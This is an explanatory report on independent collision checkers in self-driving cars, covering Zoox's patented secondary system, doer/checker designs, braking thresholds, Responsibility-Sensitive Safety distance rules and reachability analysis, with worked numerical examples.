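# Independent collision checkers in self-driving vehicles and their value against rare avoidance failures

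## How a self-driving vehicle plans its path, and where a second check fits

A self-driving vehicle's automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake it without a human driver. Several times a second, the system reads its sensors, detects what surrounds the vehicle and produces a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The primary planner is the main system that perceives the scene and proposes the trajectory. Some vehicles also carry a collision checker, a second system that checks the proposed trajectory and can override it.

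Zoox, an American robotaxi company, uses such a checker. In August 2026 it published the framework of its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints the company's description. Zoox divides its driving software into localization, perception, prediction, planning and control, and adds the checker as an extra layer with its own perception.

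### One braking decision

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 29 miles per hour, past a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. Braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13²/(2 × 7), or about 12 metres, to stop. It covers the other 13 metres in one second, so the brakes must take hold within a second of the pedestrian's appearance.

Localization places the car on its map, using satellite positioning, motion sensors and landmarks. Perception combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning picks a trajectory that avoids those future positions, in this case by braking, and control turns the trajectory into braking and steering commands. The cycle then repeats with new sensor readings. *The Impact of Operational-Data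 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the cycle in much the same order.

An error can enter at any of these stages, and perception can fail in many ways. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing in front of a vehicle whose perception model has no training category for dogs. A detector trained on summer images may miss people in winter coats. Fog, snow or a failing sensor can degrade the image. The network's confidence score is an unreliable warning of such errors, because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

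Suppose perception misses the pedestrian for the whole second. The later stages all work correctly, but prediction has no pedestrian to work on, so planning returns a smooth path straight ahead and control follows it accurately. Even a mathematical guarantee on the planner would not help. As Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell*, a certifiably safe trajectory is safe only with respect to the objects the system has observed and the motions it has predicted.

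The prediction can be wrong too. Perception may detect the pedestrian in time, but the system may wrongly predict that they will stop at the edge of the van. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, note that another road user's intention can change abruptly, for reasons the available measurements may not reveal. The trajectory may also be out of date. If planning stalls for half a second, control follows a path that starts 6.5 metres behind the car and may have been planned before the pedestrian appeared. A Carnegie Mellon University patent by Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, guards against this with timeouts, so that later stages discard any value older than a set limit.

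Most of these problems can occur without anything breaking. Hanselaar's group cite an analysis of disengagements, when automated driving ends during a supervised test. It attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to "functional insufficiencies", meaning limits of a correctly working function that particular circumstances expose. A second system that looked only for broken parts would therefore have missed most of the problems behind these disengagements. Disengagements are not crashes, however, so the percentages may not carry over to collisions.

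The five-stage chain also simplifies current practice. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a large model whose components train together and exchange learned numerical codes. Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and road layouts alongside those codes, partly so that the vehicle can validate its decisions while driving. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories the model generates. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that competitors' reliance on single "end-to-end" systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. But the trajectory is a useful place for a check whether or not he is right, because even a planner with no readable intermediate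 stages has to output a path.

### Proposing and checking

Engineers call this arrangement doer/checker. A complex component, the doer, proposes an action, and a simpler component, the checker, accepts or rejects it. In the Carnegie Mellon patent, the doer may fail in any way, even maliciously, and safety depends on the checker. Developers can then focus their most demanding verification work on a small piece of software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) has the same aim and describes a runtime monitor as part of a "small trusted base".

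The checker should be simpler than the planner because checking a path takes far less work than finding one. A planner has to search through all the ways the car could steer, brake and accelerate over the next few seconds, a space so large that practical planners often sample it at random. In the patent's version, the checker lays the proposed path over a grid of the road, in which each cell is either passable or blocked, and simulates the drive cell by cell. If the path touches a blocked cell, the checker rejects it. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a similar checker in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. It computes the free space around the car from its own processing of sensor data and accepts a trajectory only if it lies entirely within that space.

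One could instead run two full planners and compare their outputs. Philip Koopman, the first-named inventor on the patent, objected to this on a panel reported in TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*, saying that for many driving functions "there isn't a single right answer". One planner might wait behind a double-parked van while the other goes round it, and both could be safe. A checker needs only criteria for an acceptable plan, so such harmless differences need not trigger it.

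Checking a path is easy, however, only if the grid already contains every obstacle, as the patent's discussion assumes. If the checker uses the primary planner's grid and a pedestrian is missing from it, the checker will approve the fatal path because the cells along it appear empty. To catch that error, it needs its own perception, which is the hard part of the problem. This perception can be somewhat simpler than the planner's, since a blocked cell is blocked whatever stands in it. But as Ferreira and colleagues explain, a factory robot can compare its braking distance with the range to any object its laser detects, whereas a car that stopped for every detected object would hardly be usable. The car has to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, which takes richer sensor data and, usually, machine learning, so a road-going checker loses some of the simplicity that justified it.

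### Why a veto needs a fallback

When a collision checker rejects a bad trajectory, the vehicle needs another one to follow. Cutting the power makes an industrial saw with a faulty controller safe, but a car travelling at 13 metres per second keeps moving when it loses its trajectory, with nothing steering it.

In the Carnegie Mellon design, a second doer/checker pair continuously prepares a fallback trajectory. A selector passes on the primary trajectory if it has passed its check, and otherwise the fallback if that has passed. When neither is available, the selector sends a basic stop command that applies the brakes and cuts the throttle. The fallback trajectory must end with the vehicle stopped. To show why, the patent gives the example of a vehicle that swerves around a fallen tree, resumes its old speed, and then meets a boulder that was beyond sensor range when the swerve began.

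Hanselaar and colleagues observe that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state, which makes a brake-only fallback hard to justify there. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design with more fallback options. The vehicle first continues the last planned manoeuvre if it is still usable, then turns to a prepared fail-safe trajectory, and makes an emergency stop only as a last resort. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that an industry working group compared published architectures and found that the most suitable ones share a doer/checker/fallback pattern. The group scored the designs on qualitative criteria such as availability and simplicity, so its finding is an engineering judgement and is not based on crash data.

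Timing limits all of these. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no available control action avoids the failure. A system that reacts only after the vehicle has entered that set cannot prevent the failure. In the example, a veto that applies the brakes after 1.2 seconds comes too late for braking alone to avoid the pedestrian. But the car would still have 9.4 metres in which to slow, and would hit the pedestrian at about 6 metres per second instead of 13. A count of collisions would not reflect that difference, but a count of serious injuries might.

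### The two errors of a checker

Each time a checker runs, it either allows a trajectory or intervenes, so it can be wrong in two ways. In a missed intervention, it allows a trajectory that leads to an avoidable collision. In a false intervention, it overrides a safe trajectory, usually by braking.

Mehmed and colleagues point out that a false intervention can cause a collision, because the driver behind may not expect sudden braking on a clear road. In their example, the error occurs without any malfunction. The checker's cruder perception draws a slightly larger outline around a neighbouring object than the planner's does, so the checker rejects a safe path that clips the outline. Shrinking the outlines would prevent this error but would also let through some paths that are too close to other objects. For a given quality of perception, reducing one type of error usually increases the other.

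This makes a single accuracy figure nearly useless. Salako and Muhammad use a hypothetical log of 50,000 checks with two missed interventions and two false ones, which gives an accuracy of 99.992%. They define a miss broadly, as any failure to intervene when the trajectory breaks a safety condition fixed in advance. The accuracy would be the same if all four errors were misses, but the checker would be much more dangerous.

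The two kinds of error are hard to count because they leave different evidence. If the checker allows a trajectory and nothing later interferes, the log records the outcome. If the checker brakes, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use a counterfactual simulation, which replays the event with a different driver or system in one of the vehicles. They must also guess how other road users would have responded. A company that reports how many collisions its checker "prevented" is relying on such a simulation.

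### What independence can mean

A second check is most useful when it does not repeat the mistakes of the system it checks. Developers describe their checkers as "independent" or "separate", terms that can mean several different things.

Separate computers protect against a hardware failure but do little about a software defect, because two copies of the same program can be expected to fail together, according to the Carnegie Mellon patent. Different algorithms reduce that risk. If both systems use the same camera, though, mud on the lens blocks the view for both, and separate sensors of the same type may all fail in the same smoke. Shared training data is a less visible link. Two neural networks with different designs may both miss an overturned truck if they were trained on the same images and none of those images showed one. Separate teams help keep one group's assumptions out of both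 systems, unless the whole field shares the assumption. Zheng and colleagues mention an icy road that neither the planner nor the safety layer models. When one condition defeats both systems at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Hanselaar and colleagues call even real diversity between systems "necessary but insufficient" for detecting an insufficiency at runtime. Two different systems can disagree, but neither has access to the truth, so the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. A checker with the power to override resolves the disagreement by a rule that favours caution.

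Public descriptions rarely specify all of this. Zoox says its checker uses separate perception and algorithms, which would make it more independent than separate software alone would, but less than separate sensors would. Waymo calls its validation layer separate, but the learned component that generates its trajectories also produces signals for validating them.

These forms of independence are separate from the independence of whoever decides that the vehicle may go on the road. A collision checker is part of the car, built or bought by the company that profits from it, and it works in fractions of a second. An outside assessor examines the company's evidence over weeks or months. Koopman's *Independence and Safety* counts a review as independent when competent reviewers have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. That condition concerns people and their pay, so no arrangement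 of sensors can meet it. A company could have an excellent checker and no outside review, or the reverse. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that Zoox's framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

### Emergencies too rare to count

Zoox's main safety measure is an estimate of how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The company acknowledges that this kind of measure is not sufficient for rare collision-avoidance situations, which happen too seldom to change the estimate much. Driving records may not capture these situations either. Zoox told Axios in August 2026 that it had 3 million miles of real-world driving data, which would probably not include an emergency that arises once in ten million miles.

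These are also the situations in which a collision checker should be useful, because the primary planner has encountered them least. But it is hard to measure how much a checker helps in an emergency that its developers may never have recorded. Design documents can show which errors a checker is able to catch, and reliability theory can bound the gain from adding one fallible system to another. Experiments measure the gain directly, though mostly in simulation. Crash investigations document a small number of real failures, and fleet records cover many miles but few emergencies. Developers can also stage emergencies in simulation and require the vehicle to do at least as well as a human driver, but much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the emergencies and the driver used for comparison.

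## Design documents: how Zoox's collision checker overrides the planner

Zoox applied for three patents on its collision checker within about six weeks at the end of 2018. The earliest, *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), describes a second system that brakes when the main one has failed to detect a collision or stopped working. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), which continues an application from December 2018, sets out the tests a trajectory must pass and what the car does when a trajectory fails. *Collision Avoidance System* (King, Smeds and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on the checker's separate parts, including one that monitors the car's components for faults.

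The inventors call the planner the "primary system" and the checker the "secondary system". *Perception Collision Avoidance* also calls the checker the "collision avoidance system", or CAS, a name that Zoox's job notices use too. Drafters write patent applications to cover as many versions of an idea as they can, so almost every feature in these texts comes with a "may" or an "in some examples". The version described below is the one that the three filings work out most fully.

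### Two trajectories from the planner

The primary planner sends the checker a main trajectory for normal driving and a contingent one in case the main trajectory proves unusable. The contingent trajectory might bring the car to a gentle stop, braking at 5 or 10 feet per second squared (about 1.5 or 3 metres per second squared). If the main trajectory changes lanes, the contingent one might stay in lane or pull over onto the shoulder. The checker selects one and sends it to the controllers for the brakes and steering.

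It makes sense for the planner to prepare the fallback because it has the map and the full set of sensors, so it can pick a better stopping place than a simple checker could. Preparing the fallback in advance also means it remains available if the planner crashes. But the planner bases both trajectories on the same picture of the road. If it has missed a pedestrian, neither trajectory allows for them, and the fallback avoids them only if it happens to stop the car soon enough. The checker therefore has to test both.

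### How the checker finds and follows objects

The checker works from part of the sensor data that the planner receives, typically lidar and radar. *Collision Avoidance System* describes one version that detects objects with lidar alone and estimates the car's own movement from motion sensors and wheel rotation. The checker may work without a map, because a collision depends only on the car's position relative to the things around it.

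Most lidar points come from the road surface, so the software removes those first. It divides the space into small cubes, estimates the tilt of the surface in each one, and treats any surface tilted less than about 15 degrees as possible ground. It then joins the flat cubes into a road surface and deletes them. The remaining points may be obstacles. The checker can also drop distant points to save time. If the car is moving at 15 miles per hour and no vehicle is approaching, it might ignore everything more than 200 feet away.

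In many versions, each remaining object has a position, a size and a speed but no label. This helps when a dog matches none of the planner's training categories, because the dog still produces lidar points above the road. But without labels, the checker has little besides size and motion for determining which objects matter. In King and colleagues' design, the vehicle drives over an object the size of a baseball because braking would be more dangerous. Size is not always enough, since a checker that brakes for a crouching child will also brake for an empty cardboard box of the same size.

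To predict a collision, the checker also needs to know how objects are moving. In the filings, it usually estimates this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements. For each object, the filter stores an estimate and its uncertainty. It first moves the object forward at its estimated velocity and increases the uncertainty, since the object may have sped up or turned. When a new measurement arrives, the filter shifts the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. In the simplest case, the fraction of the distance it shifts is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance (the squared standard error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement.

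Suppose the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 2.0 metres from the kerb, with a standard error of 0.2 metres, and the lidar measures 2.3 metres, with a standard error of 0.1 metres. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 2.24 metres. Its variance is (1 − K) × P, or 0.008, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 metres, slightly smaller than the lidar's. The filter also corrects the velocity in this step, because a pedestrian who keeps appearing ahead of the prediction must be walking faster than estimated.

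A checker needs several position readings to estimate an object's speed reliably. Two readings taken a tenth of a second apart, each with an error of 0.1 metres, give a speed with an error of about 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Fitting a line through five such readings, spread over 0.4 seconds, reduces the error to about 0.3 metres per second. A checker that must not brake for false alarms therefore has to use some of the available time to collect readings.

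The Kalman filter suits a checker because its equations are few and engineers can inspect them. It also needs no training images, so it cannot inherit a gap in the planner's training set. But it can only track objects that an earlier step has detected. In the arrangement shown in the filings, both systems also use the same sensors, so a blocked lidar would affect both.

The checker estimates an object's velocity and uses it to predict the object's motion over the next few seconds, in the simplest version along a straight line. This works for a pedestrian already crossing the road, but gives no warning of one standing at the kerb and about to step out. It can also raise false alarms on bends. An oncoming car following a curve of 50 metres' radius at 10 metres per second will be about 1 metre off the straight-line prediction after one second and 4 metres off after two, which is more than the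 width of a lane. The filings also allow more elaborate predictions, including models of how road users behave, but these make the checker more complex.

### Four tests of a trajectory

King and colleagues' checker puts each trajectory through four tests in turn. It first rejects the trajectory if the planner produced it longer ago than a set limit. Next it compares the trajectory with the car's current and previous positions, and perhaps with the last three trajectories, to catch sudden jumps. It then checks whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, given the limits on its steering angle, steering speed and acceleration. *Perception Collision Avoidance* describes a further test for paths that cross a surface too rough to drive on.

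These tests catch stalled software and garbled output, but they don't use information about other road users, so a smooth, recent and drivable path into a pedestrian would pass them all.

The collision test checks whether the car's path meets or comes close to an object's predicted path, and whether both will be there within the same window of time. If a cyclist clears a junction four seconds before the car arrives, the paths cross but there is no conflict. To allow for measurement errors, the checker can draw a box around the car and each object, enlarge the boxes by a margin, and test whether they overlap. It may also calculate a probability of collision and treat a trajectory as "collision free" if that probability stays below a threshold. It can check the objects in order of distance, starting with the nearest, and a single predicted collision fails the trajectory.

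A moving car is seldom exactly on its planned path. The patent abstract titled *Reference Trajectory Validating and Collision Checking Management* describes a second computer that measures how far the car has strayed, predicts the path it will drive to get back to the planned one, and checks that predicted path for collisions.

### Waiting until the last moment to brake

When the checker predicts a collision, it calculates the latest moment at which maximum braking would still avoid the object, and treats the trajectory as valid until that moment is close. Meanwhile it sends the planner a warning, which can include the time to the collision, its location, and the object's size, position and speed. The planner may then correct the trajectory itself. In an example from *Perception Collision Avoidance*, the checker warns that a collision is four seconds away and that it will intervene in two.

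In the inventors' example, the checker predicts at 11:30:40 that the car will collide with an obstacle in five seconds. Stopping takes three seconds, so the deadline is 11:30:42. If the obstacle is stationary and the three seconds are the duration of the stop, this deadline is earlier than necessary. A car that brakes evenly to a halt in three seconds travels only as far as it would in 1.5 seconds at its original speed, so it could start braking as late as 11:30:43.5.

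Some caution is sensible, because a car that waits until the last possible moment to brake has no margin for error. For example, a car travelling at 13 metres per second needs 13.9 metres to stop if it brakes at 20 feet per second squared (6.1 metres per second squared), the rate its checker uses. If it starts braking at that distance on a damp road, where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it reaches the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. The filings don't specify the size of the margin, which they describe as a "threshold amount of time" for the developer to set.

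### The ladder of responses

When the main trajectory fails, the checker tries ranked alternatives in order and uses the first one that passes its tests. The braking rates in the table are examples from the filings.

| Trajectory | Source | When the car follows it | Braking, and stopping distance from 13 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Primary planner | It passes, or the predicted collision is still distant | Normal driving |
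| Contingent | Primary planner | The main one fails, or a component does, and this one passes | 1.5 or 3 m/s²: 55 or 28 m |
| Collision avoidance | Checker | Both of the planner's trajectories fail | As much as the situation needs |
| Maximum braking | Checker or brake and steering controller | No other trajectory is usable | 4.6 or 6.1 m/s²: 18 or 14 m |

The checker usually makes its own trajectory by keeping the steering of the contingent trajectory and adding braking. It tests the result, adds more braking if the collision remains, and tests again. A limit on the number of attempts stops this search from running past the braking deadline. The checker can also change the steering, but braking along the planner's existing path is much simpler than finding a new path around the obstacle.

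A failed trajectory sends the car down a level, with one exception. If the checker's trajectory already brakes as hard as possible and still leads to a collision, the checker may use it anyway. King and colleagues explain that the bottom level may lock the steering angle, whereas the checker's trajectory continues to follow the lane. Both brake equally hard, so on a curve it is better to keep steering. The car can also tighten its seat belts and prepare its airbags.

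The kind of problem affects how hard the car brakes. *Perception Collision Avoidance* generally pairs a predicted collision with a hard stop and a planner fault with a gentle one. Signs of a fault include a loss of power, a long period without communication, and a trajectory that makes no physical sense. In these cases, the checker has seen no obstacle that would justify a hard stop. It keeps watching for obstacles during a gentle stop and can switch to a hard one.

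The checker can also order a gentle stop on weaker evidence than a hard stop. Before a hard stop, it may require that lidar and radar both indicate a collision, that it has tracked the object for a minimum time, and that the uncertainty in its estimate is below a limit. This stricter standard protects the traffic behind the vehicle. In April 2024 a motorcycle hit a braking Zoox test vehicle from behind. Zoox told the US road safety regulator that the driving software had wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard.

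Control can move down the ladder at any time, but it moves back up only after a release signal. The signal can come from an automatic component or from a remote operator, who talks to the passengers and checks the car's data before letting it resume. Until then, the checker may keep using its stored contingent trajectory and ignore newer ones from the planner. The inventors' stated reason is to avoid frequent switching between trajectories. There is also reason to distrust the planner's next trajectory when it has just proposed one that would hit something.

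A false intervention can leave the car standing in traffic until somebody responds. Zoox's remote staff suggest or approve routes but do not drive. The company's description, as reprinted by CleanTechnica, does not mention whether the staff also release a car that the checker has stopped.

### A missed pedestrian, step by step

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the parts work together. A car is travelling at 13 metres per second along an open street. A pedestrian on the pavement, 45 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right of the centre of the car's path, is walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second. The kerb is 3 metres from that centre line. The primary planner has missed the pedestrian. The checker needs half a second of tracking before it treats a detection as reliable, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond.

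Including a margin on each side, the car sweeps a strip 3 metres wide. If the pedestrian keeps walking, they will be inside that strip from 2.3 to 4.3 seconds after the start. The car reaches the crossing point at 3.5 seconds, so the collision test fails.

The checker has enough evidence at 0.5 seconds, when the car is 38.5 metres away. A hard stop at 6.1 metres per second squared takes 13.9 metres. The brake delay adds 2.6 metres and a safe gap adds 1 metre, for a total of 17.5 metres. The car will be that close at 2.1 seconds, so the checker can wait another 1.6 seconds before it must intervene. It leaves the main trajectory in place and sends the planner a warning. If the planner responds and the brakes take hold by 1.0 second, braking at 2.7 metres per second squared is enough, and passengers would notice little more than a firm stop.

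Suppose instead that the planner doesn't respond to the warning, but the pedestrian reaches the kerb at 1.3 seconds and stops. The filter's estimate of their speed falls towards zero over the next few readings. By the deadline, the straight-line prediction no longer enters the car's path, so the checker never brakes. Waiting until the deadline lets the checker take into account what the pedestrian actually does, which partly makes up for its crude prediction.

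If the pedestrian walks on, the main trajectory fails at 2.1 seconds and the checker checks the contingent one. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car would reach the crossing point at almost 9 metres per second with the pedestrian still in front of it, so that trajectory fails too. The checker then increases the braking to about 6 metres per second squared, which stops the car a metre short.

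The contingent trajectory, a gentle stop, could have halted the car in time if the checker had triggered it by about 1.05 seconds. The checker instead waited until the last moment at which *hard* braking would work, when a gentle stop was no longer enough. A developer could keep the gentle stop available by setting the threshold a little over a second earlier. But the pedestrian is still on the pavement at 1.05 seconds, so the car would also brake for everyone who walks up to the kerb and stops, which could happen many times a day on busy streets. A single threshold controls this choice between late, hard interventions and early, unnecessary ones, and none of the three filings gives its value.

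How long the checker must track an object before braking involves a similar choice. If the pedestrian appears only 25 metres ahead, directly in the car's path, a checker that needs 0.5 seconds of tracking stops the car 2 metres short of them. If the checker needs 0.8 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at 4.8 metres per second. The extra 0.3 seconds might prevent many false alarms elsewhere, and whether that is worth it depends on how often each situation arises.

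### From the patents to the car

Zoox's filings allow several designs for the checker, and it is mostly unknown which one Zoox chose. The checker may have no neural networks, different networks from the planner's, or identical ones. It may use its own computer or a similar one, and it may track objects on its own or start from the planner's list. If it relied on that list alone, it would miss the same objects the planner missed.

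The legal claims, which define what a patent protects, are broad in the same way. The main claim in the 2022 filing requires a second system with its own processors that detects an object from at least part of the sensor data and tests both trajectories. It does not require a different method of detection. In *Perception Collision Avoidance*, the pairing of a learned planner with a Kalman or particle filter appears only in narrower, dependent claims. (A particle filter does a similar job by tracking many guesses at once.)

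All three filings suggest that part of the checker's output might be certified as accurate in "99.99% of scenarios, or higher". This figure is an aim, written before Zoox had any public service, and the inventors do not define a scenario. If it applied to single checks made ten times a second, it would allow an error about every 17 minutes. The filings also mention certification to ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's standard for functional safety. That standard covers faults in electronics and software, but not a lidar that works perfectly and still gets too few points back from a dark coat.

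Zoox's job notices are closer to the product, and they describe a more complicated checker than the simplest one in the patents. The *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* notice says that the checker's perception combines "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" and must run on limited computing power. The *Software Engineer* notice uses nearly the same words and mentions machine learning engineers who need to understand the effect of their models. The *Director Collision Avoidance System* notice lists the algorithms' inputs as lidar, radar, cameras and long-wave infrared, which detects body heat. The *Manager, Motion Planning Collision Avoidance* notice refers to a motion planning and control team within the checker's organisation, which fits a checker that makes its own trajectories.

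Job notices describe work a company wants done, and a team may use deep learning in only some parts of a system. Still, these notices make it unlikely that the deployed checker is the small, fully inspectable program that the patents allow. The additional sensors and networks should help the checker find more pedestrians, especially in the dark. But they also make it more like the planner, and it is unclear from the notices whether the two share training data.

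The 2026 framework confirms that the checker has its own perception and can intervene. The Next Web (2026) counted this among the framework's "genuinely unusual" features. The idea is older, as the Carnegie Mellon doer/checker patent shows, though describing such a checker in a public safety case may be unusual. Axios observed that publication gives regulators and researchers something concrete to scrutinise, but the framework covers the checker in a single sentence, which does not name the sensors, the fallback trajectories or the rule for when to brake.

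The framework also gives no rate of missed or false interventions. Zoox probably has some figures, since the director's notice says the team is responsible for measuring the checker's accuracy. Even if Zoox published its risk estimate for the whole vehicle and its operations, the estimate would not show how much the checker contributed to safety. To show this, Zoox would have to run the same situations with the checker on and off, and report how often the two systems missed the same object.

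## Formal rules and parallel systems: other ways to judge a trajectory

The checker in Zoox's patents rejects a trajectory when the car's path meets another road user's predicted path, which in the simplest version is a straight line. To avoid relying on a single prediction, some developers derive a minimum distance from how hard each car could brake, and others calculate every position another road user could reach. A few companies have built a second driving system, so the car has two trajectories to choose from.

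### A following distance based on assumed braking

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). No car can rule out being in a crash, since a car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway can do nothing if one of them drives into it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash and be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Its five rules cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

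The rule about hitting a car from behind sets a minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes time ρ (rho) to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

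The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. The formula therefore compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is enough because b_max is larger than b_min. Once the cars are at the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

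Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.75 metres while it responds, reaches 16 metres per second, and then needs 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. The minimum gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

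| Assumption | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 25.7 m | 1.7 |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 21.0 m | 1.4 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 28.5 m | 1.9 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 39.8 m | 2.7 |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or harder | 36.4 m | 2.4 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 15.0 m | 1.0 |
| Response takes 1 second | 38.1 m | 2.5 |

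The rear car's braking makes the largest difference to the following distance. A developer who is confident that the car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared can let it follow 10 metres closer. But the car will then have to brake that hard whenever the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the driver behind may not be able to do the same.

The value for the front car, b_max, is harder to justify, because the rear car cannot determine what brakes and tyres the front car has. If the front car braked at 10 m/s² when the rule allowed for 8, a rear car that started at the minimum gap and braked at only 4 would hit it at about 4.7 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high b_max is a safer assumption but leads to extremely defensive driving, so they want regulators to settle the values. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua later asked developers, in *The Mobileye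 safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, which in RSS is partly set by numbers such as b_max.

Under Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below d_min and keeps braking until it has restored the gap or stopped. The 2017 paper proves that a car behaving this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead keeps to the assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a second proof of the rule for distances along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems. RSS also suits a checker because the checker can calculate a limit for each neighbouring vehicle separately and apply the strictest one, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

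These proofs don't cover whether the car has perceived its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and limit RSS to "nominal safety", which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. If perception measures the front car's speed as 15 metres per second when it is 12, the rule requires a gap of 25.7 metres, although the car needs almost 31. If perception misses the front car altogether, there is no gap to calculate and the trajectory passes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way to break safety down into conditions that a program can check, and discusses what a full proof of a driving system's safety would still need.

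Mobileye counts perception failures separately from decision failures, and defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. In its 2017 paper, Mobileye calls for at least two independent subsystems able to detect any given object. RSS was therefore not meant to make up for perception failures such as a missed pedestrian.

RSS also defines safety by responsibility rather than by whether a collision was avoidable. If a driver ahead brakes harder than b_max, a rear car that followed the distance rule is not to blame for the crash, though a longer gap might have prevented it. The fifth rule covers some of these cases by requiring the car to avoid a crash it did not cause if it can do so safely.

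### Every place another road user could reach

The RSS distance allows for the worst one car can do along one lane. Reachability analysis extends this to all directions and all road users. The software calculates every position each road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on their speed, acceleration and turning. A trajectory passes if the car never overlaps the areas calculated for that moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried the method in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. They state that the guarantee covers only the behaviours and uncertainties in their model.

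These areas grow quickly. A car in the next lane travelling at 13 metres per second might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared or brake at 8. After one second, it could be anywhere within a stretch of 5.5 metres. After two seconds the stretch is 21 metres long, and after three it is 42. If the car may also change lanes, the area soon covers most of the road ahead, and almost no useful trajectory lasting several seconds would pass.

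The solution is to drive only a short part of the planned trajectory at a time and always keep a verified way to stop. The checker takes the first fraction of a second of the planner's trajectory and adds a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. If this combination stays clear of every area that other road users could reach, the car drives the short first part and stores the manoeuvre. The checker repeats the test from the new position on the next cycle. If the new combination fails, the car follows the stored manoeuvre, which passed the test one cycle earlier, so it doesn't have to find an escape route during an emergency.

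*Better Safe Than Sorry* describes a version in which each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. Only the fail-safe trajectory has to avoid the worst-case areas. The planned one can rely on ordinary predictions, so the car can drive normally while keeping the fail-safe trajectory available.

A checker that allowed for anything physically possible would hardly let a car move in a city. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) considers only the areas that other road users can reach while obeying traffic rules. The resulting guarantee, called "legal safety", is that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow those rules. It no longer applies if an oncoming driver crosses a solid line into the car's lane. Like RSS, the method protects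 against a defined set of behaviour, and many of the emergencies relevant to this report begin with behaviour outside that set.

Pek and colleagues designed the method as a layer on top of an existing planner. It checks the intended trajectory and supplies a fallback in critical situations. They demonstrate it in critical urban traffic scenarios. Such scenarios can show whether a legally safe fallback exists and whether the software finds it. Measuring how often the layer would override a safe trajectory would also require running it through long stretches of uneventful driving.

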